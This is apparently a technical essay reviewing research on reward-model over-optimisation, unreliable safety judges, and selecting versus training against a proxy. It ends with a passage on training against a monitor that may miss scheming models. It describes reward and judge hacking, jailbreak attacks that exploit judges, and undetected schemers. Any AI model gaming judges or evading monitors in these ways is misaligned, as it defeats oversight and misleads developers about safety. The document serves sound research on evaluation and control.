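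El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the share of candidates a developer keeps should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation ρ of 0.9, the developer should keep at least the top 49 per cent, and with 0.99 at least the top 14 per cent. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any judge could meet this standard, but the rule is too strict as a general requirement because it comes from cases with heavy-tailed errors. With normal errors, a judge with ρ = 0.6 still gives a good result when it picks one candidate in 200. Even with power-law errors, the reversal can come late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the true scores also follow a power law, it appears only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

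In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation algorithm, a seemingly good proxy fails. The algorithm has one setting, the size of the steps by which it adjusts its recommendations. The proxy predicts a user's satisfaction over 100 rounds but underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape what the user wants. Across 100,000 settings, predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest predicted satisfaction (61,099) had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best setting reached 56,539. The satisfaction formula makes such a failure easy, because an almost perfect match in one round can count thousands of times as much as a near miss. They do not regard the example as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a wrong assumption inside a proxy can produce a heavy tail without any random noise.

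Developers rarely know the tail of a judge's error distribution, because measuring errors that affect one candidate in a thousand takes thousands of direct tests. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers therefore cannot locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument is theoretical and does not establish how far that point is from current practice. Experiments can help estimate this if researchers have a true score to compare with the proxy.

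### The KL divergence of choosing the best of *n*

Such experiments usually measure optimisation pressure by KL divergence. For *best-of-n* selection, in which the proxy picks the highest-scoring of *n* replies to a prompt, the usual figure is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The derivation uses each possible reply's rank *u* on the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random reply's rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of *n* replies has density *nu*^(*n*−1), which concentrates near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(*nu*^(*n*−1)) under that density. The average of log *u* is −1/*n*, which gives the formula.

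| *n* | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3.40 − 0.97 = 2.43 |
| 200 | 5.30 − 0.995 = 4.30 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Generating 200 replies instead of 30 takes almost seven times as much compute and adds less than two nats of divergence. The formula does not depend on the proxy's quality, because only ranks matter, so a useless proxy applies as much optimisation pressure as a perfect one. Ties in the proxy score make the actual divergence somewhat lower. The same figures apply to choosing among configurations if the developer drew their settings at random.

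### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation in language models but had not measured it carefully, because that would have taken too many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, held out a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model's replies against each proxy, either by best-of-*n* selection or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

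The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly errors pull it down later. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

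Under best-of-*n*, the gain falls slowly after its peak. If the peak came at *n* = 200, the formula implies that the gain would be 3 per cent below the peak at *n* = 1,000 and about 28 per cent below it at *n* = 60,000, and would not reach zero until *n* was about 80 million. A developer who picks from a few hundred replies is therefore unlikely to see the gain collapse if the proxy behaves like these reward models. These figures don't apply to training with reinforcement learning, where the same KL divergence can produce a different amount of over-optimisation.

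Larger proxies had a smaller β and allowed more optimisation before the peak. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, whereas training once on four times as many improved it substantially. Developers therefore can't make up for a shortage of labels by training longer on the ones they have.

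Gao, Schulman and Hilton interpret the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. If the only problem were independent normal noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, but more slowly. They attribute that slower rise to regressional effects and most of the later fall to extremal ones, as the replies move away from those the proxy was trained on. The curves alone can't confirm this explanation, since heavy-tailed noise would also produce a fall. The researchers thought their GPT-3-family models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can, which is a greater concern with current agents.

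The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels would help. If developers divide the optimisation distance into *k* equal parts and train a new proxy on new labels for each part, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, assuming α and β stay the same for every proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not test this prediction. The gain comes only from reducing the losses in the β term, so new labels would not remove the regressional part.

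*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. The paper measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies, so a language model again took the place of human judges.

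These results partly answer Maier and colleagues. In a controlled setting, researchers could predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes. But they needed gold scores to fit the curves, so a developer with a new judge and no direct results could not fit them.

### How many labels a given amount of pressure needs

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more comparisons helped, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model a large collection of possible replies whose true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Each prompt makes some of these replies suitable, and each reply is suitable with probability *p*. A high *p* means that different prompts share many suitable replies, so comparisons made for one prompt are useful for others. The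 developer has *M* comparisons between pairs of replies and a KL budget *K*. The average gain in true score over the original model then satisfies

gain ≤ *s*√(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

Whichever is scarcer, labels or optimisation, sets the limit, and adding more of the other does not raise it.

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. One uses only the KL budget. The original model chooses replies without knowing their scores, so the score *R* of its chosen reply, measured from the mean, satisfies

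average of exp(*tR*) ≤ exp(*t*²*s*²/2) for every *t* > 0

A standard inequality limits how far an average can move when the distribution changes: the new average of *tR* is at most *K* plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(*tR*). Dividing by *t* gives

gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *ts*²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/*s*, where it equals *s*√(2*K*). So a policy that stays close to the original model can't concentrate on its very best replies.

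The other bound uses only the labels. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different replies, and the labels contain no information about any other reply, so its expected score is the mean. The gain therefore can't exceed what the developer would get by always picking the best suitable reply among those in the comparisons. On average, at most 2*pM* of the compared replies are suitable. Let *Z* be the score of the best one, measured from the mean and counted as zero if it is negative. The average of exp(*tZ*) is at most one plus the sum of the corresponding averages for the individual replies, so it is no more than (1 + 2*pM*)exp(*t*²*s*²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the best *t*, as before, gives *s*√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

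Noise in the labels doesn't change either bound. Aouad and colleagues also show that the ceiling is roughly attainable. They take about √(2*M*) replies, compare every pair, and pick the suitable reply that ranks highest. When the KL budget is small, they sample fewer replies. For large budgets, this method comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. With noisy labels, they rank replies by their share of wins, and the loss from misranking shrinks towards zero as *M* grows.

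The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of labels:

| *pM* | Ceiling, in multiples of *s* | KL at which the two limits meet | Matching *n* in best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.26 | 5.3 | about 550 |
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 | about 5,400 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 | about 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 12.2 | about 540,000 |

Increasing *pM* from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the ceiling from 3.9 to 4.45 spreads. If *p* were 1 and each comparison cost five dollars, as a graded attack does in the running example, the extra 9,000 comparisons would cost 45,000 dollars, three-quarters of the developer's budget. Doubling the ceiling from 3.9 spreads would require a *pM* of about 8 trillion.

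The extra labels raise the ceiling only if the developer also optimises harder. Choosing the best of 200 replies uses 4.3 nats, which limits the gain to 2.93 spreads, and labels become the tighter limit only when *pM* is below about 37. Training a useful judge can take far more than 37 comparisons. At this level of pressure, the construction ranks 74 replies by comparing every pair, which takes about 2,700 comparisons, and the proxies in the 2022 study were close to chance below 2,000. More labels can still bring a poor judge closer to the ceiling, even when they don't raise it.

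Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in line with log(*pM*), since a larger budget risks over-optimisation. Their theorem supports only part of this advice, because it explains why gains run out but not why the true score would fall. The proxy they use to attain the ceiling is the expected true score given all the labels, which already includes the Bayesian correction for the optimiser's curse. Optimising that proxy harder stops raising the expected true score at some point but never lowers it. A fall requires a proxy with uncorrected errors, as trained reward models have.

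### Testing the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts that users had written for a public chatbot comparison site. A language model wrote 600 replies to each prompt, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in all. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-*n* selection to 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score across values of *n* up to 8,192.

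When the labels always matched the gold scores, a curve of the form *a* + *b*√(log *M*) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks (*R*² from 0.970 to 0.992). The curve also fitted when the researchers replaced best-of-*n* by reweighting the same replies to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning. When realistic noise changed about a third of the labels, *R*² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

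The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as √*M* or a straight line in *M*, which had *R*² values of 0.803 and 0.571 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. The evidence for the square root of log *M* in particular is weaker. For the same proxy, a curve in log *M* without the square root had an *R*² of 0.990, against 0.992 with it, and fitted slightly better once the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin. Each fit used ten trained proxies and left *a* and *b* free, so the experiment tested the shape of the growth but not the ceiling of 3.9 or 4.45 spreads.

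The recorded peaks are also higher than a developer should expect in practice, because the researchers used the gold score to find the best *n*. A developer without a gold score has to guess when to stop or run direct tests. The larger datasets added new prompts but kept 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results don't show whether the benefit came from more comparisons or more varied prompts.

The normal distribution in the theory is only an approximation. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad replies than of good ones. The assumption of independent scores is less realistic still, because it means that labels give no information about a reply that never appeared in a comparison. Real reward models generalise from similar replies, and in the experiment they had to, because all the test prompts were new. The overlap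 *p* stands in for this ability, but nobody can read its value off a dataset. A developer can therefore use the formula to predict slowly diminishing returns from labels, but can't calculate the ceiling for a particular judge.

In both the 2022 and 2026 experiments, the gold reward was a model's score. If the gold model overrates confident replies, the proxies learn to do the same, and optimisation that favours such replies also raises the gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this gap between the labels and what people want. The measured curves may therefore show less over-optimisation than human graders would find.

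## How judges and reward models hold up in language models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with 6,642 human labels instead of a gold model. Its researchers attacked four open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using requests for 100 harmful behaviours from a standard test set. Human raters scored the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. Because they rated compliance, instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

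### Safety judges on replies to attacks

Most attacks fail, so labelling every reply would have used up the budget on plain refusals. A separate judge, StrongREJECT, therefore screened the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They agreed with 1,437 of the flags and rejected 5,205, or 78 per cent. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

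A large number of false alarms doesn't by itself make StrongREJECT a bad judge, since even a good judge raises many when harmful replies are rare. The main result is harder to explain this way, because half of the 2,746 labelled replies used to test four other judges were harmful. On average, those judges were only slightly more accurate than the 50 per cent expected from guessing (the paper gives both 53 and 57 per cent). Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the replies. With the same attack method, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45 per cent on replies from Llama-3.1-8B to 58 per cent on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Errors that vary between models like this can lower ρ by changing the ranking of configurations.

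Moving the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful would not have helped much. The *area under the curve* (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful reply as more harmful than a random harmless one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. One judge, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's replies, depending on the attack.

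People saw only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so none of these figures is a judge's average accuracy. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 replies are plain refusals, which any judge recognises. A judge that is right on all of those and on half of the other 1,000 is 95 per cent accurate overall, but only 50 per cent accurate on the difficult replies. A judge can therefore agree with people on 95 per cent of ordinary replies, as the Gemini judge did in the audit of 1,050 prompt-reply pairs, and still be close to guessing on the flagged ones. An automated attack searches for flagged replies, so the replies it finds are among the difficult ones.

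Unlike automated red-teaming, tuning for safety favours configurations with few flags, so the most dangerous errors are harmful replies that the judge passes. People labelled none of the replies that StrongREJECT passed, so the audit provides no estimate of how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. The audit is better evidence of how well the judge works for automated red-teaming than for choosing the configuration with the lowest judged failure rate.

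### Corrected rankings and panels of judges

Two of the five attack methods use a judge's feedback as they search. One generates up to 10,000 replies to a request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. The paper classes the other three methods as independent of the judge, although it describes one of them as using a judge to refine its requests.

The researchers corrected an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that people also called harmful. As a hypothetical example, if the judge gives an attack a success rate of 90 per cent and has a precision of 20 per cent, the corrected rate is 18 per cent. If the success rate is 50 per cent and the precision is 60 per cent, the corrected rate is 30 per cent. In one case in the paper, the method that generates thousands of replies had the highest success rate before correction and the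 lowest after it.

This correction suits an evaluation that stops at the first flagged reply. If an attack produces several flagged replies to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher. At the audit's overall precision of 22 per cent, five flagged replies would include a harmful one about 70 per cent of the time if the judge's errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones. The paper still recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour.

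Adding more judges was less useful. The researchers measured agreement with a score of 1 − *H*(*p*), where *p* is the share of judges that call a reply harmful and *H* is the binary entropy in bits. Four unanimous judges score 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19, and an even split scores 0. On several behaviours the judges agreed almost completely and were mostly wrong. Three of the judges were right on 51 to 59 per cent of all replies, but on only 17 to 30 per cent of the replies that every other judge got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would not have dropped on those replies, so they share weaknesses that a majority vote can't remove.

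Dropping the behaviours that are hardest to judge looks more promising. Keeping only the 41 easiest of the 100 raised average accuracy to 70 per cent. But the researchers chose these behaviours for their high measured accuracy and then reported accuracy on the same labels, so the optimiser's curse probably accounts for some of the gain. A safety test without the hard behaviours would also miss any harm those behaviours involve.

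The audit gives little direct evidence that attacks come to exploit a particular judge. As the attacks progressed, harmfulness as judged by people stayed roughly flat, but the judges' scores did not rise consistently either. The screening may have hidden some change, because people labelled only flagged replies.

### Test accuracy and human votes on the tuned system

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked whether standard tests can predict, before tuning, which reward model will produce the best system. They tuned nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The model wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model picked the best reply and scored the rest. The researchers then trained each copy on the resulting pairs of better and worse replies. Visitors to a public comparison site cast 12,190 blind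 votes comparing the tuned models with each other and with three untuned ones.

Four of the tuned models clearly beat the original, with ratings of 1200 to 1216 against 1178. Another was slightly ahead and four were slightly behind, all within the margin of error. On the usual rating scale, the best model's 38-point lead means it would win about 55 per cent of comparisons with the original. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated system.

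Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with these ratings. But Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the result shows only that the benchmark couldn't distinguish between the leading models. The best measures in their own benchmark correlated with the human ratings at 0.77 to 0.80. With nine systems, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. These measures were also the best of many the researchers tried, so the correlations would probably be lower for a new set of reward models.

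A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of replies best predicted the quality of the system tuned on it. Its ability to rank 20 existing chatbots, which is close to what ρ measures, had almost no correlation with that quality. Its results in its weaker categories were a better predictor than its average, and Frick and colleagues suggest this is because training can exploit any weak area. A safety judge's average over all kinds of harm would therefore be a poor summary.

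In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested many more reward models, but without human votes on the results. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 replies on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The correlation between benchmark scores and results on these tests was 0.87. However, choosing from 16 replies applies only about 1.8 nats of optimisation pressure. The 113 models also ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

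The benchmark predicted less when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train systems by reinforcement learning. The starting model averaged 54.1 on a set of downstream tests. Weak reward models gave worse results, but all those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced systems that scored similarly, at around 60. These figures come from the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so they would not show any later decline from over-optimisation.

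Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse when they came from a different line of models than the one in training, or had learned from different prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to use a good reward model's recipe to train one for their own system, instead of downloading the finished model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, claims that its scores correlate more closely than those of other benchmarks with the results of both selection and reinforcement learning.

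Judges that write out their reasoning before scoring face a similar problem. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which these judges consistently beat judges that give only an answer, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once researchers trained models on the judges' scores.

These studies leave largely untested whether a better reward model makes an assistant safer. The leading reward models picked the right reply on 88 to 97 per cent of the safety prompts in *RewardBench 2*, but none of the seven tests used for the 0.87 correlation measured safety. Frick and colleagues removed unsafe prompts before training, so their votes don't measure the effect on safety either.

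### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy counts how often a reward model puts two replies in the right order. Training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose an assistant gives one of two replies to a prompt, with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂. It gives the better one with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training adjusts θ. The average score then rises with θ at the rate

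*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

If the assistant gives each reply half the time and the scores are 1 and 0, this slope is 0.25. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.50, the slope is 0.0025 and training starts a hundred times more slowly, although both reward models rank the replies correctly. Rescaling helps only if the reward model scores everything in a narrow band. If it scores nonsense at −1 and all sensible replies near 0.5, rescaling does not help, because a trained assistant rarely writes nonsense.

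In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. They measure the spread by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across replies that the current model is likely to give. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold fall in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. They also prove, in a simplified setting where each reply has its own adjustable number, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

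The variance depends on both the assistant and the reward model, so the best reward model for one assistant may be a poor one for another. This could partly explain the drop that Malik and colleagues saw when they mixed lines of models, though their experiment did not test this. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with higher variance could even produce better results than training on the true reward.

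The formula also shows why rare failures are hard to train away. If only one reply in 100 is harmful, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when half are harmful, so the initial slope would be about a twenty-fifth as large even with a perfect reward model or direct human scores.

Some ranking errors can even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that underrating a mediocre reply may steer the model away from it and towards better ones. The paper therefore proposes accuracy measures that weight each error by how much it harms training.

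### Training on a judge when the right answers are known

School mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check a judge's verdicts throughout training without paying human graders. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) to write solutions that a judge would accept. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and it did not change during training. The table shows the smaller model's results on 200 test problems before training and after 150 steps.

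| Judge (parameters) | Judge's AUC before training | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
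| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

A judge's AUC was a good guide to how much it damaged the model, since ranking the judges by AUC gives almost the same order as ranking them by the model's final accuracy. But AUC did not identify a judge that improved the model. Even with the best judge, acceptance rose by 11 points and accuracy did not change.

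To test whether the training method itself was at fault, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 9.6. None of the five judges used with that model raised its average accuracy by more than 3.7 points at any checkpoint, and the best judge left it unchanged at the end. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the correct answers as the reward, so the table shows the harm from weak judges but can't show that training with a strong judge missed a possible gain.

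Across all 12 pairs of model and judge, those with a higher AUC tended to have fewer additional wrong answers accepted late in training. The rank correlation was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Pairs that share a judge or a model are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Judges with similar AUCs could also behave differently. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the Llama 3.1 judge started with almost the same AUC, but in the later steps the Qwen judge accepted 86 per cent of wrong answers and the Llama judge accepted 76 per cent.

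The accepted errors were often easy to miss. In one solution, every step was correct until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A judge that rewards fluent reasoning would accept it, and a hurried human grader might too.

### A legal-reasoning run with both scores logged

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, logged the proxy and the true score throughout one training run. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for the number of citations and legal terms in its reply and for the reply's length. This proxy is a hand-written formula, not a learned model, and it measures only the style of an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

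During training, the average proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer. The share of its replies that ended with the required yes or no fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent.

Sahoo and Shenk told the model to put its answer last and limited replies to 256 tokens. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than fits within that limit, so replies grew until they filled it. The final line, where the answer was meant to go, may have been cut off. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer, but the researchers have not done this.

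The true score was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The test results imply an average of about 0.10 before training, because the model answered most questions and was right only slightly more often than wrong. They imply about 0.03 afterwards, because it answered hardly any. A developer watching only the logged average would have seen a small decline while the system became almost useless. Safety tests have the same weakness if they give an empty or evasive reply a neutral score.

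Sahoo and Shenk also built a warning score to detect replies that looked lawyerly without being correct. It depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so after training nearly every reply scored close to the maximum and the score no longer separated good replies from bad ones. They conclude that a check on a proxy must not use the same features as the proxy. The study is one run with one random seed, so the size of the collapse may not be typical, but the reward for length and the token limit explain much of it.

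### Where tuning on a proxy worked

Developers can repair some of a judge's weaknesses once they know about them. After a training run collapsed into replies with no real content, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) retrained judges with 20,000 added examples of such replies. The new judges rejected nearly all of these replies, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, with a chance-corrected agreement score (kappa) of 0.90.

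Fresh expert grades can also keep a proxy useful as the model changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and wrote a critique and a score for each piece. Training directly on these scores took up to about 100,000 graded samples and raised the average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Ye and Benton measured the cheaper methods against these gains.

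The proxy was a copy of the model being trained. Given only the expert's grading instructions, it recovered 8 per cent of the gain for stories and 39 per cent for plans before the expert's score began to fall. The proxy was then fine-tuned on the expert's critiques, and this was repeated at intervals with critiques of the model's latest work. For plans, the refreshed proxy matched direct training with a tenth of the expert samples. For stories, it recovered about 80 per cent of the gain with as little as a twentieth of the samples, and all of it with a third.

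Rewriting the proxy's instructions took a thirtieth to a fiftieth of the expert samples but recovered at most about 35 per cent of the gain in either task. For the plans, the rewritten instructions did no better than the originals. The proxy's agreement with the expert before training only partly predicted the result. A proxy given worked examples could agree closely with the expert and still lead to over-optimisation sooner than one given written grading rules.

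In the running example, direct training would require 100,000 expert grades at $5 each, for a total of $500,000, more than eight times the developer's $60,000 budget. Refreshing the proxy would require 10,000 expert grades and 100,000 proxy scores at 2.5 cents each, for a total of $52,500, which is within the budget.

The saving would be smaller if critiques cost more than scores. Direct training needs only a score from the expert, but the refreshed proxy needed a written critique with the expert's full reasoning. A version trained on scores alone was much less robust. If a critique cost three times as much as a score, the tenfold saving for plans would shrink to about threefold, and the threefold saving for stories would disappear.

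Ye and Benton compared how many expert samples each method needed. They did not compare what each achieved for the same money, and neither task measured safety. When direct training continued too long, the model's outputs lost their variety, so the researchers had to choose a stopping point by hand. The expert was a language model, so the comparison shows how well a cheaper model can learn a stronger model's grading, but not whether people would prefer the results.

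## Training on a proxy compared with selecting by it

When Wang trained small models on a fixed judge, the models learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. A developer could instead keep the judge out of training and use it only to reject finished candidates. Under some conditions, this produces a much safer system than training on the judge, even though both methods favour candidates with high proxy scores.

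### Rejecting candidates until one passes

Suppose half of a developer's candidates are safe, meaning that their true scores meet the required standard. A judge passes 95 per cent of the safe candidates and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. The developer draws candidates one at a time, rejects those that fail and accepts the first that passes. The chance that the accepted candidate is safe is

P(safe | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90

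The number of earlier rejections does not affect the probability that a pass is safe, because those rejections reduce the chance of reaching a safe pass and the chance of reaching any pass by the same factor.

Rejection works because it leaves the candidates unchanged, and so the judge's error rates on them stay the same. Training on the judge changes the candidates, and if a small change is enough to get an unsafe candidate past the judge, training may produce that change before it makes the candidate safe. Suppose half the candidates are still unsafe after training, but 95 per cent of them now pass, the same rate as for safe candidates. The chance that a passing candidate is safe is then 0.475/0.95, or 50 per cent, the same as with no judge. The developer would see the overall pass rate rise from 52.5 to 95 per cent and could easily mistake this for progress.

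Selecting by a proxy means discarding the candidates it rejects. In this example, the developer needs about two draws on average to get an accepted candidate. If only 1 per cent of candidates were safe, the developer would need about nine, and the accepted candidate would still have only a 9 per cent chance of being safe. Drawing nine system prompts costs little, but the developer may be unable to afford nine full training runs.

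### Where the argument weakens

The calculation assumes that the developer knows what share of candidates is safe. But candidates often come from one team and one recipe, so they may share a fault. Suppose the recipe is equally likely to be good, with 90 per cent of its candidates safe, or bad, with 10 per cent safe. If the first candidate passes, it still has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If the first two fail and the third passes, its chance is only 57 per cent, because the failures suggest a bad recipe. If the developer keeps testing until a candidate passes, the accepted candidate is safe 75 per cent of the time on average, since even a bad recipe eventually produces a pass.

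Taking the highest scorer is also riskier than using a fixed pass mark. Suppose one in 100 unsafe candidates exploits a flaw in the judge and outscores every safe candidate. With a fixed pass mark, these candidates are among the 10 per cent of unsafe candidates that pass, so the accepted candidate is still safe 90 per cent of the time. If the developer takes the highest scorer of 200, there is a 63 per cent chance that it is one that exploits the flaw, as with the erratic judge described earlier.

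*The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a case of this from genomics. AI agents produced solutions to a problem, and a test on 15 synthetic transcription factors (proteins that bind to DNA) served as a proxy for a benchmark covering 53 real ones. In a pool of 114 independent solutions, as more solutions were compared, the proxy's top choice scored worse on the benchmark, because the solution with the highest proxy score was defective. In another pool of 83 with no defective solutions, the top choice improved and then levelled off. The decline depends on a single solution in one pool, so it shows that selection can fail without any training, but not how often.

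Developers also learn from rejections, which raises the share of safe candidates if they find out which recipes produce unsafe models and abandon them. But if they find out only which designs pass, they are adjusting designs by hand to satisfy the proxy, as training on it does automatically. If this raised the pass rate of unsafe candidates from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance that an accepted candidate is safe would fall from 90 to 76 per cent.

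A similar problem arises when each candidate is a modified copy of an earlier survivor. If the copy was exactly as safe as its parent, and the judge's errors on the two were unrelated, passing a second test would raise the chance that the copy is safe from 90 to 99 per cent. But a copy of an unsafe survivor may keep whatever let its parent pass. If 90 per cent of such copies pass, the second test raises the chance only to 91 per cent. A search that makes thousands of small changes and keeps those that raise the score is very close to training.

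### How much training must improve the candidates

The 50 per cent result assumes that training teaches candidates to pass without making any of them safer. But a model that learns to refuse the dangerous requests a judge recognises may also refuse similar requests that the judge would miss. The table gives the chance that a passing candidate is safe, and shows how such a gain in safety could offset the judge's lower accuracy after training. The judge still passes 95 per cent of safe candidates.

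| Unsafe candidates that pass | 50% of candidates safe | 70% safe | 90% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 30% | 76% | 88% | 97% |
| 50% | 66% | 82% | 94% |
| 95% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

If training leaves the judge unable to tell safe candidates from unsafe ones, training has to raise the share of safe candidates from 50 to about 90 per cent to match rejection without training. If the judge still passes only 30 per cent of unsafe candidates after training, a safe share of 75 per cent is enough.

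*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, turns this trade-off into an inequality. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers do not want. A training process may produce an aligned model (with probability *A*), a schemer that the monitor detects (*W*), or a schemer that it misses (*S*). The post assumes that training against the monitor removes every detectable schemer. The question is whether their probability, *W*, shifts to aligned models or to undetected schemers.

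Let *R* be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetected schemers. Before training the ratio is *A*/*S*, and afterwards it is *RA*/*S*. Only these two kinds of model remain, so the new probability of an undetected schemer is

*S*′ = *S* / (*S* + *RA*)

This is no higher than *S* when *S* + *RA* is at least 1. Since *A* + *W* + *S* = 1, the condition becomes

*R* ≥ 1 + *W*/*A*

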